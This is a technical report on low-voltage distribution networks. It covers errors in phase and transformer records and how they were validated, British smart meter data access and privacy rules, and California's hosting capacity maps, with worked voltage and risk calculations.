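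Solar panels make the problem worse, because voltages on different phases rise together when the sun is out. *A data-driven approach for topology correction in low voltage distribution networks* (Liu, Timmerman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this on Dutch networks by using data from periods of low solar output, such as the hours after sunset.

### How researchers checked the answers

Li and colleagues measured accuracy against the home connections they took to be correct, but they do not explain how they established those connections. Outage logs could provide an independent check, since homes that lose power at the same moment probably share a transformer, but the 2026 paper lists the logs only as optional evidence.

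Three other studies describe their checks. *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, by Blakely and Reno of Sandia National Laboratories, uses data from the north-eastern United States. Lee and colleagues studied 13 feeders in North Carolina. *Phase Identification Report*, by Psarra, Gardner and colleagues (2023), tests methods for the British operator National Grid in Milton Keynes.

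| | Homes | Records in error | Accuracy of the method | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 8,331 | About 20% | Over 95% | Not explained |
| Sandia | 1,055 | About 9% | About 99.5% | Agreement within each transformer, street photographs |
| North Carolina | 3,961 | About 5% | 98.6% | Field visits to flagged meters |
| Milton Keynes | 1,347 | 48% | 83% | Door-to-door survey |

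The only study that surveyed homes whether or not an algorithm had flagged them reported the lowest accuracy. The studies with higher figures all used weaker checks, but their networks and data also differed, so the stricter check may not fully explain the gap.

The Sandia researchers had no field survey. Their algorithm sorted homes into clusters by voltage, gave each cluster the phase that most of its homes had in the utility's records, and repeated this for 121 four-day periods. They counted a result as validated if all the homes on a transformer were assigned to the same phase. This test cannot detect a transformer whose homes were all assigned to the wrong phase, although photographs of the overhead wires confirmed some of the results. The 9% is also the lowest figure from three feeders. Blakely, Reno and Feng (2019), in slides with the same title as the paper, give 16% and 18% for two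 nearby feeders whose records the utility had spent less time correcting.

In North Carolina, the method flagged 248 phase labels, and engineers confirmed that 191 were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have replaced 57 correct labels with wrong ones. Most of these false alarms were at the far ends of feeders, on long service wires, where solar exports raise the voltage most. The 98.6% accuracy figure also counts every unflagged label as correct. When Lee and colleagues ran the method again without the utility's phase labels, engineers confirmed 215 errors, so the first run had missed at least 24.

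Transformer errors were harder to find. An initial test flagged 123 meters, of which 14 were on the wrong transformer. A second test cut the list to 19, of which 10 were real errors, so it removed 100 false alarms but also missed four real errors that the first test had caught. In *Identifying Errors in Service Transformer Connections*, Blakely and Reno choose only to flag suspect transformers and leave the correction to the utility's staff. When they tried earlier methods on simulated data, most of the correlation method's errors came from the step that assigned a home to a new transformer.

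In Milton Keynes, only about a quarter of homes had a phase on record, and just over half of those records matched the survey. Random guesses would match a third of the time. Psarra and colleagues compared each meter's voltage with the three phase voltages at the substation and identified the correct phase for 1,116 of 1,347 homes. They got every home right at four substations, but only 24 of 69 at another. Most of the area's 8,809 homes were left out, mainly because fewer than half had smart meters and many meters did not return data.

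The survey itself appeared to have mislabelled the phases at six substations, because the surveyors' instrument assumes that the three phases peak in the standard order and at those substations they did not. The researchers relabelled the phases there in whichever way best matched the algorithm's output, which raised the algorithm's measured accuracy at one substation from 3% to 92%. The correction is plausible, because the survey and the algorithm already agreed about which homes shared a phase. But it means that the algorithm was judged partly against labels chosen to match its own output. The phase order also matters to a verifier, because reversing it swaps the effects that the other two phases have on a home's voltage.

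### What a few wrong records do to a guarantee

Suppose nine solar homes on a British street each export the same current into one main cable. The records show three homes on each phase, but there are actually five on the first phase and two on each of the others. Two wrong records are enough to produce this mismatch, so the records could be 78% accurate, close to the Texas figure before correction.

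If we ignore coupling between the phases, the voltage rise along the main cable is proportional to the number of homes exporting on the phase, so the real rise on the first phase is 5/3 times the calculated one. If the transformer is at 243 volts and the calculated rise is 9 volts, the verifier calculates a voltage of 252 volts and certifies the exports. The real rise is 15 volts, which takes the voltage to 258 volts, 5 volts over the legal limit of 253.

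The shared neutral makes the error larger. With three homes on each phase, the return currents cancel. With five homes on the first phase and two on each of the others, each of the four homes on the other phases cancels half of one home's current, so the neutral carries the current of three homes. If the neutral has the same resistance as a phase conductor, the voltage rise on the first phase is proportional to 5 + 3 = 8 instead of 3, or 2.67 times the calculated rise.

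A correction method that is right for 95% of homes still leaves an error on most feeders. If errors are independent, the probability that every record is right on a feeder with 50 homes is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To raise that probability to 95%, the method would have to be right for 99.9% of homes.

However, errors are not independent. Blakely and Reno found 15 customers on four neighbouring transformers who were all listed on phase B but appeared to be on phase A, probably because of one mistake about the line that supplies them. In North Carolina, 80 of the 191 confirmed errors were on one feeder, while six feeders with a total of 506 meters had none. If errors had been independent and equally likely everywhere, the chance of finding none on those six would have been less than one in ten billion.

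If errors cluster by transformer, a feeder is more likely to have no wrong records. Suppose the 50 homes are on ten transformers with five homes each, and the five records for a transformer are either all right or all wrong. The probability that every record on the feeder is right is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The average is still 2.5 wrong records per feeder, so feeders with errors have about 6.2 on average, compared with 2.7 when errors are independent. Clustered errors can also assign a whole group of homes to the wrong phase, which changes the calculated voltage more than scattered errors that partly cancel. An operator who knows only that 95% of records are right therefore cannot tell how likely a certificate is to be valid.

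### Using a confidence score in place of a known topology

A verifier could use the uncertainty directly if each home came with a reliable probability for each possible phase or transformer. The confidence score from Texas is not such a probability. It is

confidence = 0.7 × D / (1 + D) + 0.3 / (1 + e⁻ᶜ)

where D measures how much better the clusters are with the chosen transformer than with an alternative, and C is the home's correlation with the chosen transformer divided by its average correlation with the others. If the alternatives fit exactly as well, D and C are both 1 and the score is 0.57, although the data give no reason to prefer either transformer. In the published examples, Li and colleagues rescale the scores of the old and new connections so that they add up to one. One correction won by 0.511 to 0.489.

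Blakely, Reno and Feng instead use the share of time periods in which the algorithm gives the same answer. This measures consistency, but the algorithm could be consistently wrong if a long service wire distorts the result in the same way every time. Different methods can also agree and be wrong. At some substations in Milton Keynes, two algorithms using the same voltages largely agreed, but both scored below 80% against the survey.

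An operator can use field checks and conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes, to turn any of these scores into a guarantee, as follows.

1. Visit n homes and record their true phases.
2. For each home, calculate how badly the true phase fits the data, for example as one minus its confidence score.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Arrange the n results from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
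4. For any other home, keep every phase whose misfit is no greater than the threshold.

The remaining set of phases contains the true phase with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 visits and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest misfit. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but each set then contains more phases.

The verifier then has to prove that the voltage limit holds for every combination of phases in the sets. On the earlier street of three solar homes, each home could export 2.9 kW when the phases were unknown and 7.7 kW when the homes were known to be on separate phases. If the sets rule out two of the homes sharing a phase but allow any phase for the third, the worst case is two homes on one phase. Each home may then export about 4.2 kW, assuming that all three export equally and that the phases are coupled only through the neutral. A visit to the third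 home could raise the limit to 7.7 kW, so the operator can use the sets to decide where to send its engineers.

The guarantee requires the visited homes and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random visits within one area would satisfy this, but visiting only suspicious homes would violate it, as would applying a threshold from one feeder to another with a different history of errors. The guarantee also covers only one home at a time. To be 95% sure that all 50 sets on a feeder contain the true phase, however the errors cluster, an operator could set α to 0.1% for each home, but would then need at least 999 visits before the method could exclude any phase. The sets also can't account for a transformer or solar panel that is missing from the model.

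A controller can also narrow down the possible network models while it runs. In *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology*, Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe a controller that keeps a set of all the models that fit the voltages observed so far. At each step it picks one of these models and adjusts reactive power with a margin for the remaining uncertainty. If a voltage still breaks its limit, the measurement rules out some of the models. Yeh and colleagues use this to prove that the number of breaches is finite.

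This guarantee is weaker than one that excludes breaches, because the controller may learn about the network by exceeding the limit. It holds only if the true network is in the initial set, changes in demand and solar output between steps stay within a known bound, and the controllable devices have enough reactive power to correct the voltage under every model in the set. The proof uses a lossless model that treats the three phases as one, so it does not cover a wrong phase record. In simulations of a Californian network with 56 nodes, the controller also worked with the nonlinear equations. The reactive power requirement would be harder to meet on a low-voltage cable, where reactive power affects the voltage less.

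## Great Britain: what smart meters let a network operator see

Operators use voltage readings to correct wiring records. These readings could also show what is happening on a street, if they came from enough homes and arrived soon enough. Most British homes now have a smart meter that measures voltage as well as consumption, but in recent trials many meters did not respond to the operator. The usual reading is a half-hourly average, and privacy rules limit what an operator may keep about each household's consumption.

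### Readings and response rates

National Grid's *SMITN Dissemination Workshop* (2023) lists the readings that the operator collected in Milton Keynes, in the same trial that tested phase identification.

| Reading | Interval | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity drawn | Half-hourly | Total for each feeder |
| Electricity drawn | Monthly | Each home |
| Electricity exported | Half-hourly | Each home |
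| Voltage | Average over 30 minutes or one minute | Each home |
| Alarms, such as extreme voltage | At the time of the event | Each home |

The standard averaging period for voltage is 30 minutes, though operators can shorten it remotely. No rule specifies how accurately a meter must measure voltage. The consultancy report *Switching up the smart system* (LCP Delta, 2026) puts the error at up to 1%, or about 2.5 volts at the legal maximum of 253 volts.

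The Data Communications Company (DCC) runs the network that carries readings from meters to energy suppliers and distribution operators. The DCC does not store consumption data, so operators have to request it from each meter.

At the end of June 2026, 75% of British homes had a smart electricity meter and 71% had one in "smart mode", meaning that it communicates with the household's supplier, according to *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) from DESNZ, the government's energy department. That link is often unreliable. Citizens Advice (2026) found that 36% of people with smart meters regularly have to submit readings by hand.

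Distribution operators have reached fewer meters than the 71% suggests. In a trial in Milton Keynes, about 2,200 of 4,140 smart meters (53%) returned half-hourly voltages, according to the Energy Networks Association's account. Only 1,800 accepted an instruction to record voltage every minute. LCP Delta reports that over 30% of meters did not respond in a more recent trial in Yorkshire. If 53 to 70% of working meters respond, an operator can read the voltage at 38 to 50% of homes.

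SP Electricity North West's *Unlocking Value from Smart Meter Data* (2026) reports that identical requests for consumption data in north-west England drew different numbers of responses on different days. The company is starting routine collection with about 250,000 of its 1.5 million smart meters. It plans to expand gradually, because too many requests could overload the DCC's network and disrupt the alerts that meters send during power cuts.

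Coverage is also growing slowly. Large suppliers fitted 1.07 million household meters between April and June 2026, but 53% of these replaced existing smart meters. At that rate, replacing the remaining 15 million or so non-smart gas and electricity meters would take more than seven years. The government consulted in 2025 on requiring suppliers to finish by 2030.

### What a half-hourly average conceals

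On the earlier street, the transformer is at 243 volts and two solar homes are on the same phase. On a cloudy day each home exports 1 kW, but the sun comes out for eight minutes and exports rise to 5 kW.

| Minutes | Export from each home | Voltage at each home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 1 kW | 245.6 |
| 12 to 20 | 5 kW | 256.0 |
| 20 to 30 | 1 kW | 245.6 |

The average is (22 × 245.6 + 8 × 256.0) / 30 = 248.4 volts. The operator's reading is nearly 5 volts below the legal maximum, although both homes were 3 volts above it for eight minutes.

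A shorter averaging period helps only if it starts at the right time. An average over minutes 10 to 20 is about 254 volts, which reveals the breach. But if the periods run from minute 6 to 16 and from 16 to 26, each contains only four minutes of sunshine, so both average 249.8 volts. The Milton Keynes trial found that many meters start their half-hourly periods at random times, so two neighbours' latest readings may cover different periods.

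Suppose the voltage on this street never falls below 243 volts. If it exceeds 253 volts for at least one minute, the half-hourly average must be at least (1 × 253 + 29 × 243) / 30 = 243.3 volts, so only an average below that would rule out a breach of a minute or more. That threshold is only 0.3 volts above the minimum, while the meter can be wrong by up to 2.4 volts, so a half-hourly reading cannot rule out such a breach here.

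Averaging also makes it harder to identify which phase a home is on. *AMI Data Quality and Collection Method Considerations for Improving the Accuracy*, by Blakely, Reno and Ashok, reports simulations in which half-hourly data still gave the right phases, but with much lower confidence than 15-minute data.

### Missing homes and late readings

An operator can miss a breach even with exact, instantaneous readings if none come from the homes where it occurs. Suppose the two solar homes each export 5 kW but neither of their meters responds. A neighbour on the same phase exports nothing and has a working meter. The neighbour's voltage is affected only by the rise along the shared main cable, so it is 243 + 2 × 21.7 × 0.2 = 251.7 volts. That is within the limit, but both solar homes are above it at 256 volts.

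The risk depends on which homes lack a meter. The Milton Keynes trial found that customers with devices such as solar panels and car chargers are more likely than others to have a smart meter, which lowers the risk. But if each home has an independent 50% chance of responding, the operator can read all three homes in a particular group only one time in eight.

Operators fill such gaps with rough estimates. In Milton Keynes, where 47% of homes had smart meters, estimates of each feeder's daily peak were typically off by 5 to 20%. Wrong records made the errors larger. One large customer was recorded on the wrong feeder, so the estimate was too high for that feeder and too low for the correct one.

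Delay also limits what an operator can see. Meters send an alert when the power fails, and UK Power Networks, which serves London and the surrounding regions, feeds these alerts into its outage system in real time. But a half-hourly average does not exist until the half-hour is over. If it then takes d minutes to arrive, a rise that starts just after one period ends can go unnoticed for 30 + d minutes. Consumption data can be much older. Utility Week's *UK Power Networks granted access to smart meter data* reports that, under the plan Ofgem approved, the company collects half-hourly consumption data in monthly batches. This data is useful for deciding where to lay a bigger cable, but it arrives too late for controlling a battery the same day.

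A controller may have to act within seconds, as on Keele University's private network. *Smart Energy Network Digital Twins* (Deakin, Vanin and colleagues, 2023) describes protection there that disconnects the campus's generators if exports exceed about 1.6 MW for more than ten seconds. To avoid this, the control system raises an alarm after one second and reduces generation four seconds later. The network has 22 power meters that record every 30 seconds, far more often than household meters. Frequent readings still need checking, because the meter at the solar farm showed zero current on one phase throughout a sunny day.

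Slow meter readings can still be used to control voltage when the adjustments don't need to be fast. In the Yorkshire trial, called BEET, Northern Powergrid used smart meter voltages to lower the supply voltage for about 15,000 homes and businesses. According to *Smart meter insights* (Shillitoe, 2025), the readings go to a computer that recalculates the target voltage for the 11,000-volt network every 30 minutes, and automatic controls at the primary substations then adjust the voltage. The average voltage fell by 3%, and LCP Delta reports an estimated saving of £28 a year per household.

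BEET works because it changes the voltage gradually over a whole district and can leave a margin for homes it has no readings from. A controller that dispatches individual batteries close to a voltage limit has much less margin, so a verifier would have to allow for every voltage that could have occurred since the last reading, including at homes whose meters did not respond.

### When an operator may hold household consumption data

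Half-hourly consumption readings can show when people get up, go out or leave for a holiday. A 3 kW kettle that runs for three minutes adds 0.15 kWh to a reading and may go unnoticed, but a 7 kW car charger adds 3.5 kWh over a full half hour. Readings every few seconds would show the kettle too. Averaging therefore protects the household's privacy, but it also conceals voltage breaches from the operator.

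Condition 10A of the British distribution licence bars operators from processing a household's consumption over periods shorter than a month unless they meet certain requirements. One way to meet these is to have Ofgem approve a plan for ensuring, as far as reasonably practicable, that nobody can link the data to the household. Western Power Distribution, now part of National Grid, gained approval in July 2018 and UK Power Networks in February 2020, according to Networks' *Ofgem approves UKPN to access smart meter data* (2020).

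National Grid's *Smart Meter Data Privacy Plan* (2024) sets out the following procedure.

1. The company collects half-hourly readings from each smart meter and removes the details that identify the home.
2. It adds the readings together for a feeder, part of a feeder, a substation or another group of at least three homes.
3. It deletes the individual half-hourly readings and keeps the group totals for five years. It still treats these totals as personal data.
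4. It publishes totals only for feeders and substations with at least five smart meters.

National Grid also keeps a monthly total for each home, which condition 10A allows. In Milton Keynes, software identified homes with car chargers from 12 months of such totals, with a false-positive rate below 10%.

The minimum group sizes exclude many feeders but few customers. A third of National Grid's feeders serve only one or two homes, and 39% serve three or fewer. These feeders can never reach the threshold for publication, but they account for 2.7% of customers. A feeder with exactly five homes reaches it only if all five have a working smart meter. If 71% of homes have one and the chances are independent, that happens on 18% of such feeders.

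A minimum group size does not always protect privacy. Suppose a substation has 22 smart meters, with 20 on one feeder and two on another. National Grid's rules allow it to publish totals for the substation and for the larger feeder. Anyone could subtract the feeder's total from the substation's to get the total for the other two homes, and either household could then subtract its own use to find its neighbour's. The company checks for privacy risks before publishing, and would have to catch this case then.

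### What a household can refuse

National Grid relies mainly on its legal duties to justify this processing, so it does not ask each household for consent. But it needs explicit consent for trials and individual requests that involve a particular home's half-hourly data.

Suppliers originally needed a household's explicit consent to collect half-hourly readings, with a few exceptions, according to the UK government's *Smart Metering Implementation Programme*. The rules changed because of half-hourly settlement, which charges each supplier for the electricity its customers used in each half-hour rather than an estimate based on typical profiles. Ofgem's *Decision on the statutory consultation on proposals to modify electricity supply licence* (2022) allowed suppliers to use the data for this purpose. Households can still opt out, and the supplier then collects daily readings.

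The data protection regulator has advised that if a company relies on consent to process half-hourly data from a shared house, and any occupant withdraws consent, the company loses its legal basis and will probably have to stop processing the data for the whole property. Smart Energy Code Company's *Privacy Sub-Committee (PSC) Meeting 25* (2026) records this advice.

By mid-June 2026, more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement, according to the UK government's *Clean flexibility roadmap 2026 update* (2026). Settlement needs energy readings but not voltages, so the change does not help an operator check a voltage limit.

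Outside researchers and companies depend on published totals. Ofgem decided in 2023 that operators should publish aggregated consumption data unless they can justify withholding it. The operators agreed to publish at least the total for each substation, and National Grid also publishes totals for feeders. Plans for wider access are on hold. In April 2026, DESNZ and Ofgem (2026) began a review of where to store smart meter data and who should provide access to it, and suggested that the industry pause two proposals in the meantime.

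### Why the rules treat voltage differently

The licence condition applies to consumption, which National Grid defines as half-hourly real and reactive power drawn from the network. Voltage falls outside that definition, so in Milton Keynes the company could use voltage readings from individual homes, but only group totals for demand. The distinction has a physical basis. A home's voltage also depends on its neighbours and on the transformer, so a single reading is weak evidence of what that household is doing.

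Several readings together can reveal more. On the example street, a 7 kW car charger draws about 30 amps, which lowers the voltage by 12 volts at its own home and by 6 volts at a neighbour's on the same phase. An operator that compares the two meters' readings can tell which home is charging a car and, if it knows the cable resistances, roughly how much power the charger draws. The inference is less certain in practice because other large appliances cause similar voltage drops. Software in the Milton Keynes trial that looked for long drops produced many false alarms for this reason. Voltage readings still reveal some of the information that the consumption rules protect, and they reveal more when averaged over shorter periods.

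### Access in other countries

Australia gives network operators wider access than Britain does. A 2024 change to its national electricity rules entitles them to basic power-quality data from household smart meters, including voltage and current. Multiplying the two gives roughly the household's power use, which British operators can normally keep only as a total for a group of households.

In Germany the main obstacle is a lack of meters. *Power quality and local network model* (Cleenwerck, 2025) surveyed 48 European distribution operators in 2024. The German respondents had smart meters for about 1% of customers, with hourly readings, compared with 92% in the Netherlands, with readings every 15 minutes. It was mainly British operators who reported privacy as a problem in collecting data. Across the survey, 47% of operators named congestion on the communication network as their main problem.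 More permissive rules alone would therefore not give operators a live view of their networks.

### Ways to protect privacy, and what they cost

Aggregation is the main British method, but a total does not show where on the feeder the power flows or on which phase. In the earlier example, the street's three solar homes export the same total whether or not they share a phase, so a verifier that has only the total must assume that they do.

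Differential privacy adds random noise to each published figure to guarantee that including or removing any one household changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. One common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one household can contribute to the total.

If no home's half-hourly demand can exceed 10 kW and ε is 1, the noise has a scale of 10 kW and stays within 30 kW of zero 95% of the time. An error of 30 kW is 60% of the total demand on a feeder where 50 homes draw 1 kW each, but 0.6% of the total for a district of 5,000 such homes. Differential privacy therefore suits district statistics much better than controlling the network on a single street.

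Repeated publication requires more noise. With the simplest accounting, keeping ε at 1 across a day's 48 readings means using 1/48 for each, which makes the noise 48 times larger. Laplace noise also has no upper limit, so a verifier that relies on a noisy total can bound the probability of a breach but cannot rule one out.

With local processing, a meter checks the voltage itself and sends an alert only when the voltage crosses a threshold, as British meters already do. The operator learns of a possible breach without receiving detailed readings that could show what the household does during the day. However, SP Electricity North West finds that some faulty meters send inaccurate voltage alerts, and that the records linking alerts to a substation or feeder are sometimes missing. The absence of an alert is also weak evidence of safety, because a meter that has lost its connection can't send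 one.

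## California: hosting capacity maps and the assumptions behind them

Operators have to decide how much solar to allow on a street even when they cannot monitor it in real time. Engineers base that decision on the feeder's hosting capacity, the amount of generation or load it can take before it violates a voltage or thermal limit. California's three large private utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison (SCE) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), have to publish hosting capacity figures as online maps. They calculate these figures using Integration Capacity Analysis (ICA).

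### From a 2013 law to public maps

A 2013 state law, AB 327, required the utilities to submit plans by July 2015 that identified the best places for solar, batteries and car chargers. After a pilot, the regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), ordered all three utilities to map hosting capacity across their networks. Under CPUC's *Decision on Track 1 Demonstration Projects A (Integration Capacity Analysis) and B* (2017), developers would use the figures to find sites where a project was unlikely to need an expensive upgrade, and utilities would use them to approve connections faster and plan their networks. PG&E wanted to use a simpler calculation for the maps and the full one only for connection requests, but the CPUC required the full calculation for both.

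The full calculation works as follows.

1. Take one hour, with an assumed demand and the devices already connected.
2. Add some generation at one node and solve the power flow.
3. Check the loading of lines, the voltage, the change in voltage, the protection equipment and any reverse flow through switches.
4. Increase the generation until it breaks a limit. Record the last acceptable amount and the limit that stopped it.
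5. Repeat for every hour and every node, and do the same for new load.

PG&E's method uses 576 hours, according to the description attached to the CPUC's 2022 approval of the company's data-checking plan. These are the 24 hours of a typical day in each of 12 months, once with high demand (the 90th percentile) and once with low demand (the 10th). The choice of percentile accepts some risk, even though the result looks like a firm limit. If PG&E takes the percentile over the days of a month, real demand at a given hour is below the assumed minimum on about three days a month, and exports raise the voltage most when demand is low.

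The maps give separate figures for solar panels and for generation that may run at any hour. Suppose a node has room for 150 kW at 3 a.m. in April, when demand is low, and for at least 400 kW in every daylight hour. A generator that might run at any time could then connect at only 150 kW, but solar panels could connect at 400 kW. Since July 2025 the method has also had to account for projects that commit to a schedule of export limits. A battery whose schedule capped exports at 150 kW at night could connect at 400 kW without its owner paying for an upgrade. The schedule is fixed in advance, unlike the limits in South Australia, which the operator recalculates through the day.

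### Errors in the first maps

The first system-wide maps appeared in January 2019. The Interstate Renewable Energy Council (IREC), a non-profit that campaigns for better grid data, soon found results that could not be right. According to IREC's *Validation Is Critical to Making Hosting Capacity Analysis a Clean Energy Game* (2020), PG&E's map showed little or no room for new solar on about 80% of its feeders, although customers were still connecting it. The map also gave no results for about a third of PG&E's circuits, because their models failed before the power flow reached a solution. PG&E accepted that the solar figures were wrong and hired a consultant to clean up the models and flag odd results. Fourteen months after the maps appeared, PG&E seemed to have finished only the first step of the checks.

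The figures for new load had a different fault. All three utilities reported no room for new load on 60 to 70% of their networks. Three companies were unlikely to have made the same data errors, so IREC concluded that the method itself was probably at fault. NV Energy, a Nevada utility that uses the same method, found one cause. If the voltage reading for any line section is below 116 volts, on a nominal 120-volt supply, the method reports zero capacity for every feeder from the same substation transformer, because extra load on any of those feeders would lower the voltage further. This happens even if the reading is mistaken. It is consistent with a rule in the 2017 decision, which sets the capacity to zero wherever new devices would worsen an existing problem.

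Most utilities check hosting capacity results of zero because they are obviously suspicious. IREC also recommends checking a random sample of feeders for figures that are too high. This check matters more for a safety guarantee, because a figure that is too low only wastes capacity.

In January 2021 a CPUC judge ordered the utilities to hire an independent expert and submit better plans for checking their data. The expert who reviewed PG&E's plan recommended performance targets for the results. CPUC staff approved the plan a year later and "strongly suggested" the targets but did not require them. PG&E was then updating its demand profiles only once a year, so a map refreshed every month could still use demand data from the previous year.

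The complaints continued, and the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Improvements to Distribution Planning and Project Execution Process* (2024) required each utility to list its known problems and provide a schedule for fixing them. The CPUC's *Resolution E-5440* (2026) describes the utilities' August 2025 submissions. PG&E was still correcting wrong equipment settings and had assigned the wrong locations to some projects awaiting connection. SCE's map was missing more than 1,000 circuits. By mid-December, 311 were still missing, mostly looped circuits that SCE's software could not yet model. The CPUC gave SCE until 30 September 2026 to restore them.

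SDG&E declared that it had nothing to fix, but it was withholding all results for circuits that failed a privacy test. To pass, a circuit must have at least 15 customers, none with more than 15% of the load. The CPUC found that most of the withheld results reveal nothing about individual customers and ordered SDG&E to publish them.

### Two meanings of accuracy

SCE says its map is accurate because it uses the right inputs and follows the CPUC-approved method. On this view, a zero on the map is not an error if the method produces it. IREC considers a map accurate only if it shows what the network can really take. In April 2026, the CPUC settled the terms by calling SCE's meaning "accuracy" and IREC's "alignment".

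The test of alignment is the engineer's review of each application. The CPUC sorts the outcomes into four groups.

| | No upgrade needed | Upgrade needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Map shows enough capacity** | Aligned | Capacity overstated |
| **Map shows too little capacity** | Capacity understated | Aligned |

We can expect the maps to understate capacity somewhat, because an engineer can often fit in more by changing a setting on nearby equipment, and the calculation doesn't try this. Overstating capacity is more serious. It only leaves the developer with an unexpected bill if an engineer still reviews the project, but it can lead to a breach of the network's limits if the utility uses the map to approve projects without a detailed study.

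There is little evidence on how often each error occurs. IREC's *Pending Resolution from California Regulators Risks Millions in Utility Ratepayer Investments* (2026) examined a report by SCE on 507 applications to connect car chargers, and found that the map disagreed with actual conditions in 43% of them. IREC considers the data poor, and the figure does not separate cases where the map overstated capacity from cases where it understated it. From January 2027, the utilities must report all four groups and give a cause for each mismatch. They must also recommend changes to the method within 30 days of their July 2027 reports.

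The new reports will cover only applications that go through engineering review. If a project skips the review because the map wrongly shows enough capacity, nobody will count the error. Finding such cases would require voltage measurements after the project connects, or the random checks that IREC recommended in 2020.

The CPUC has confirmed that utilities must update the maps monthly for every circuit that has changed, and a utility that repeatedly updates fewer than 98% of those circuits must propose a remedy. The CPUC's proposed *Decision Revising the Integration Capacity Analysis Workshop Schedule and Ordering Grid Modernization* (2026), published in July, would cut the public workshops on the maps from four a year to two. The CPUC's consumer advocates opposed the change.

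### Capacity at a chosen risk

The Californian method tests one location at a time. On a residential street, nobody knows which homes will buy panels next, how large the panels will be or, often, which phase they will connect to. A probabilistic calculation treats these as random:

1. Choose a number of solar homes.
2. Draw their locations, sizes, phases and demand at random.
3. Solve the power flow and note whether any limit breaks.
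4. Repeat many times. The share of draws that break a limit is the risk for that number of homes.
5. Increase the number until the risk exceeds the chosen level.

*Development of Innovative Solutions to Identify and Manage Low-Voltage Distribution Grid Congestion* (Delchambre, 2025) uses random load profiles to estimate the risk that low-voltage feeders, including real ones in Brussels, will be overloaded or breach voltage limits.

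A British street with a thicker main cable than in the earlier examples shows how much the chosen risk matters. The transformer is at 243 volts, the limit is 253, and each solar home exports 5 kW, or 21.7 amps. Each service cable has a resistance of 0.2 ohm and the shared main cable 0.04 ohm, counting the return path. If we ignore the cancellation of currents in the neutral, which overstates the voltage, a home that shares its phase with others, m solar homes in all, is at

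243 + 21.7 × (0.2 + 0.04m) volts.

Six homes on one phase reach 252.6 volts and seven reach 253.4, so the street breaks the limit if seven or more solar homes share a phase. Suppose each home is equally likely to be on any phase, independently of the others. For n homes, up to 13, the risk is

3 × Σ C(n, j) × (1/3)ʲ × (2/3)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 7 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j homes out of n. With 14 or more homes, two phases can both have seven, and the formula needs a small correction for counting those cases twice.

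| Solar homes | Risk of a breach |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.14% |
| 9 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
| 14 | 45% |
| 15 | 60% |

The same cable therefore has a hosting capacity of six homes (30 kW) at 0% risk, nine (45 kW) at 5% and 14 (70 kW) at 50%.

We can count the cases exactly in this example, but on a real feeder a planner has to rely on random draws, which can miss rare cases. With seven homes, the only dangerous case is all seven on one phase. A sample of 1,000 draws has about a one in four chance of missing it, and the planner would then wrongly report that seven homes carry no risk. Random draws can therefore estimate a 5% capacity well, but proving a 0% capacity requires an argument about the worst case, such as the one that gave six homes.

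### Changing one assumption at a time

The number of solar homes a street can take depends on other assumptions as well as the choice of risk. Each row of the next table changes one assumption about the same street and gives the resulting number.

| Change | 0% risk | 5% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Planner stops at 251 volts instead of 253 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Inverters absorb reactive power (power factor 0.95) | 7 | 11 | 16 |
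| Each solar home uses 1 kW of its own output | 9 | 16 | 22 |
| Transformer set 2.5% lower | 13 | 25 | 32 |
| Installers assign homes to the phases in rotation | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The transformer setting has such a large effect because the service cable takes up 4.3 of the 10 volts of headroom, so lowering the transformer by 6 volts roughly doubles the headroom left for the main cable. The lower setting also brings the street closer to the minimum voltage on winter evenings, which this calculation does not cover. California's maps depend on a similar assumption about voltage regulators, which adjust the voltage along a feeder. For the first maps, the 2017 decision allowed PG&E and SCE to hold the regulators in a fixed position during the calculation. It also required both utilities to work with software suppliers so that the regulators could move in the calculation as they do in practice.

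Reactive power has little effect here because the cables in the example have a reactance of only a quarter of their resistance. It would have more effect on a medium-voltage line. A later section covers the inverter rules that control it.

The demand assumption is easy to overlook, but assuming that each solar home consumes one kilowatt, about as much as a small heater, raises the 5% capacity from nine homes to 16. If the planner assumes this consumption but the households are away on holiday, the street may have almost twice as many solar homes as it can take at a 5% risk.

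The effect of time resolution depends on the weather in the data. In the earlier half-hour of mixed cloud, exports averaged 2.07 kW but reached 5 kW for eight minutes. A planner who used only that average would allow 22 homes at 0% risk instead of six. But in a cloudless half-hour the average is also 5 kW, so a planner whose data include such a half-hour would correctly allow six.

These effects would differ on another feeder. For instance, lowering the transformer setting would not add capacity where a cable overheats before the voltage reaches its limit.

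### Assumed futures and actual days

A 5% risk reflects the planner's uncertainty about which phases the solar homes will be on, not the share of days when the voltage is too high. Once nine homes on the street have panels, their phases are settled. If seven share a phase, the voltage exceeds the limit whenever all seven export 5 kW, which could be every clear noon in summer. If no more than six do, it never exceeds the limit under the stated assumptions. The 2.5% risk for nine solar homes means that about 25 of 1,000 such streets would have the problem, but the planner cannot tell from the calculation which ones.

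The method behind the Californian maps adds generation at one node at a time, so the figures for different nodes cannot be added together. If two neighbouring nodes each show 400 kW, a project of that size at one may leave no capacity at the other, and the map will not show this until the next update.

The maps also leave out the part of the network where most household devices connect. The CPUC notes that the analysis does not cover the street transformer or the wires between it and the homes. Cleenwerck explains that operators traditionally modelled only the medium-voltage network, treating each low-voltage network as a single load and relying on a safety margin. On the example street, seven homes on one phase export 35 kW in total. A medium-voltage feeder with 400 kW to spare can absorb that, but the voltage at all seven homes is over the limit.

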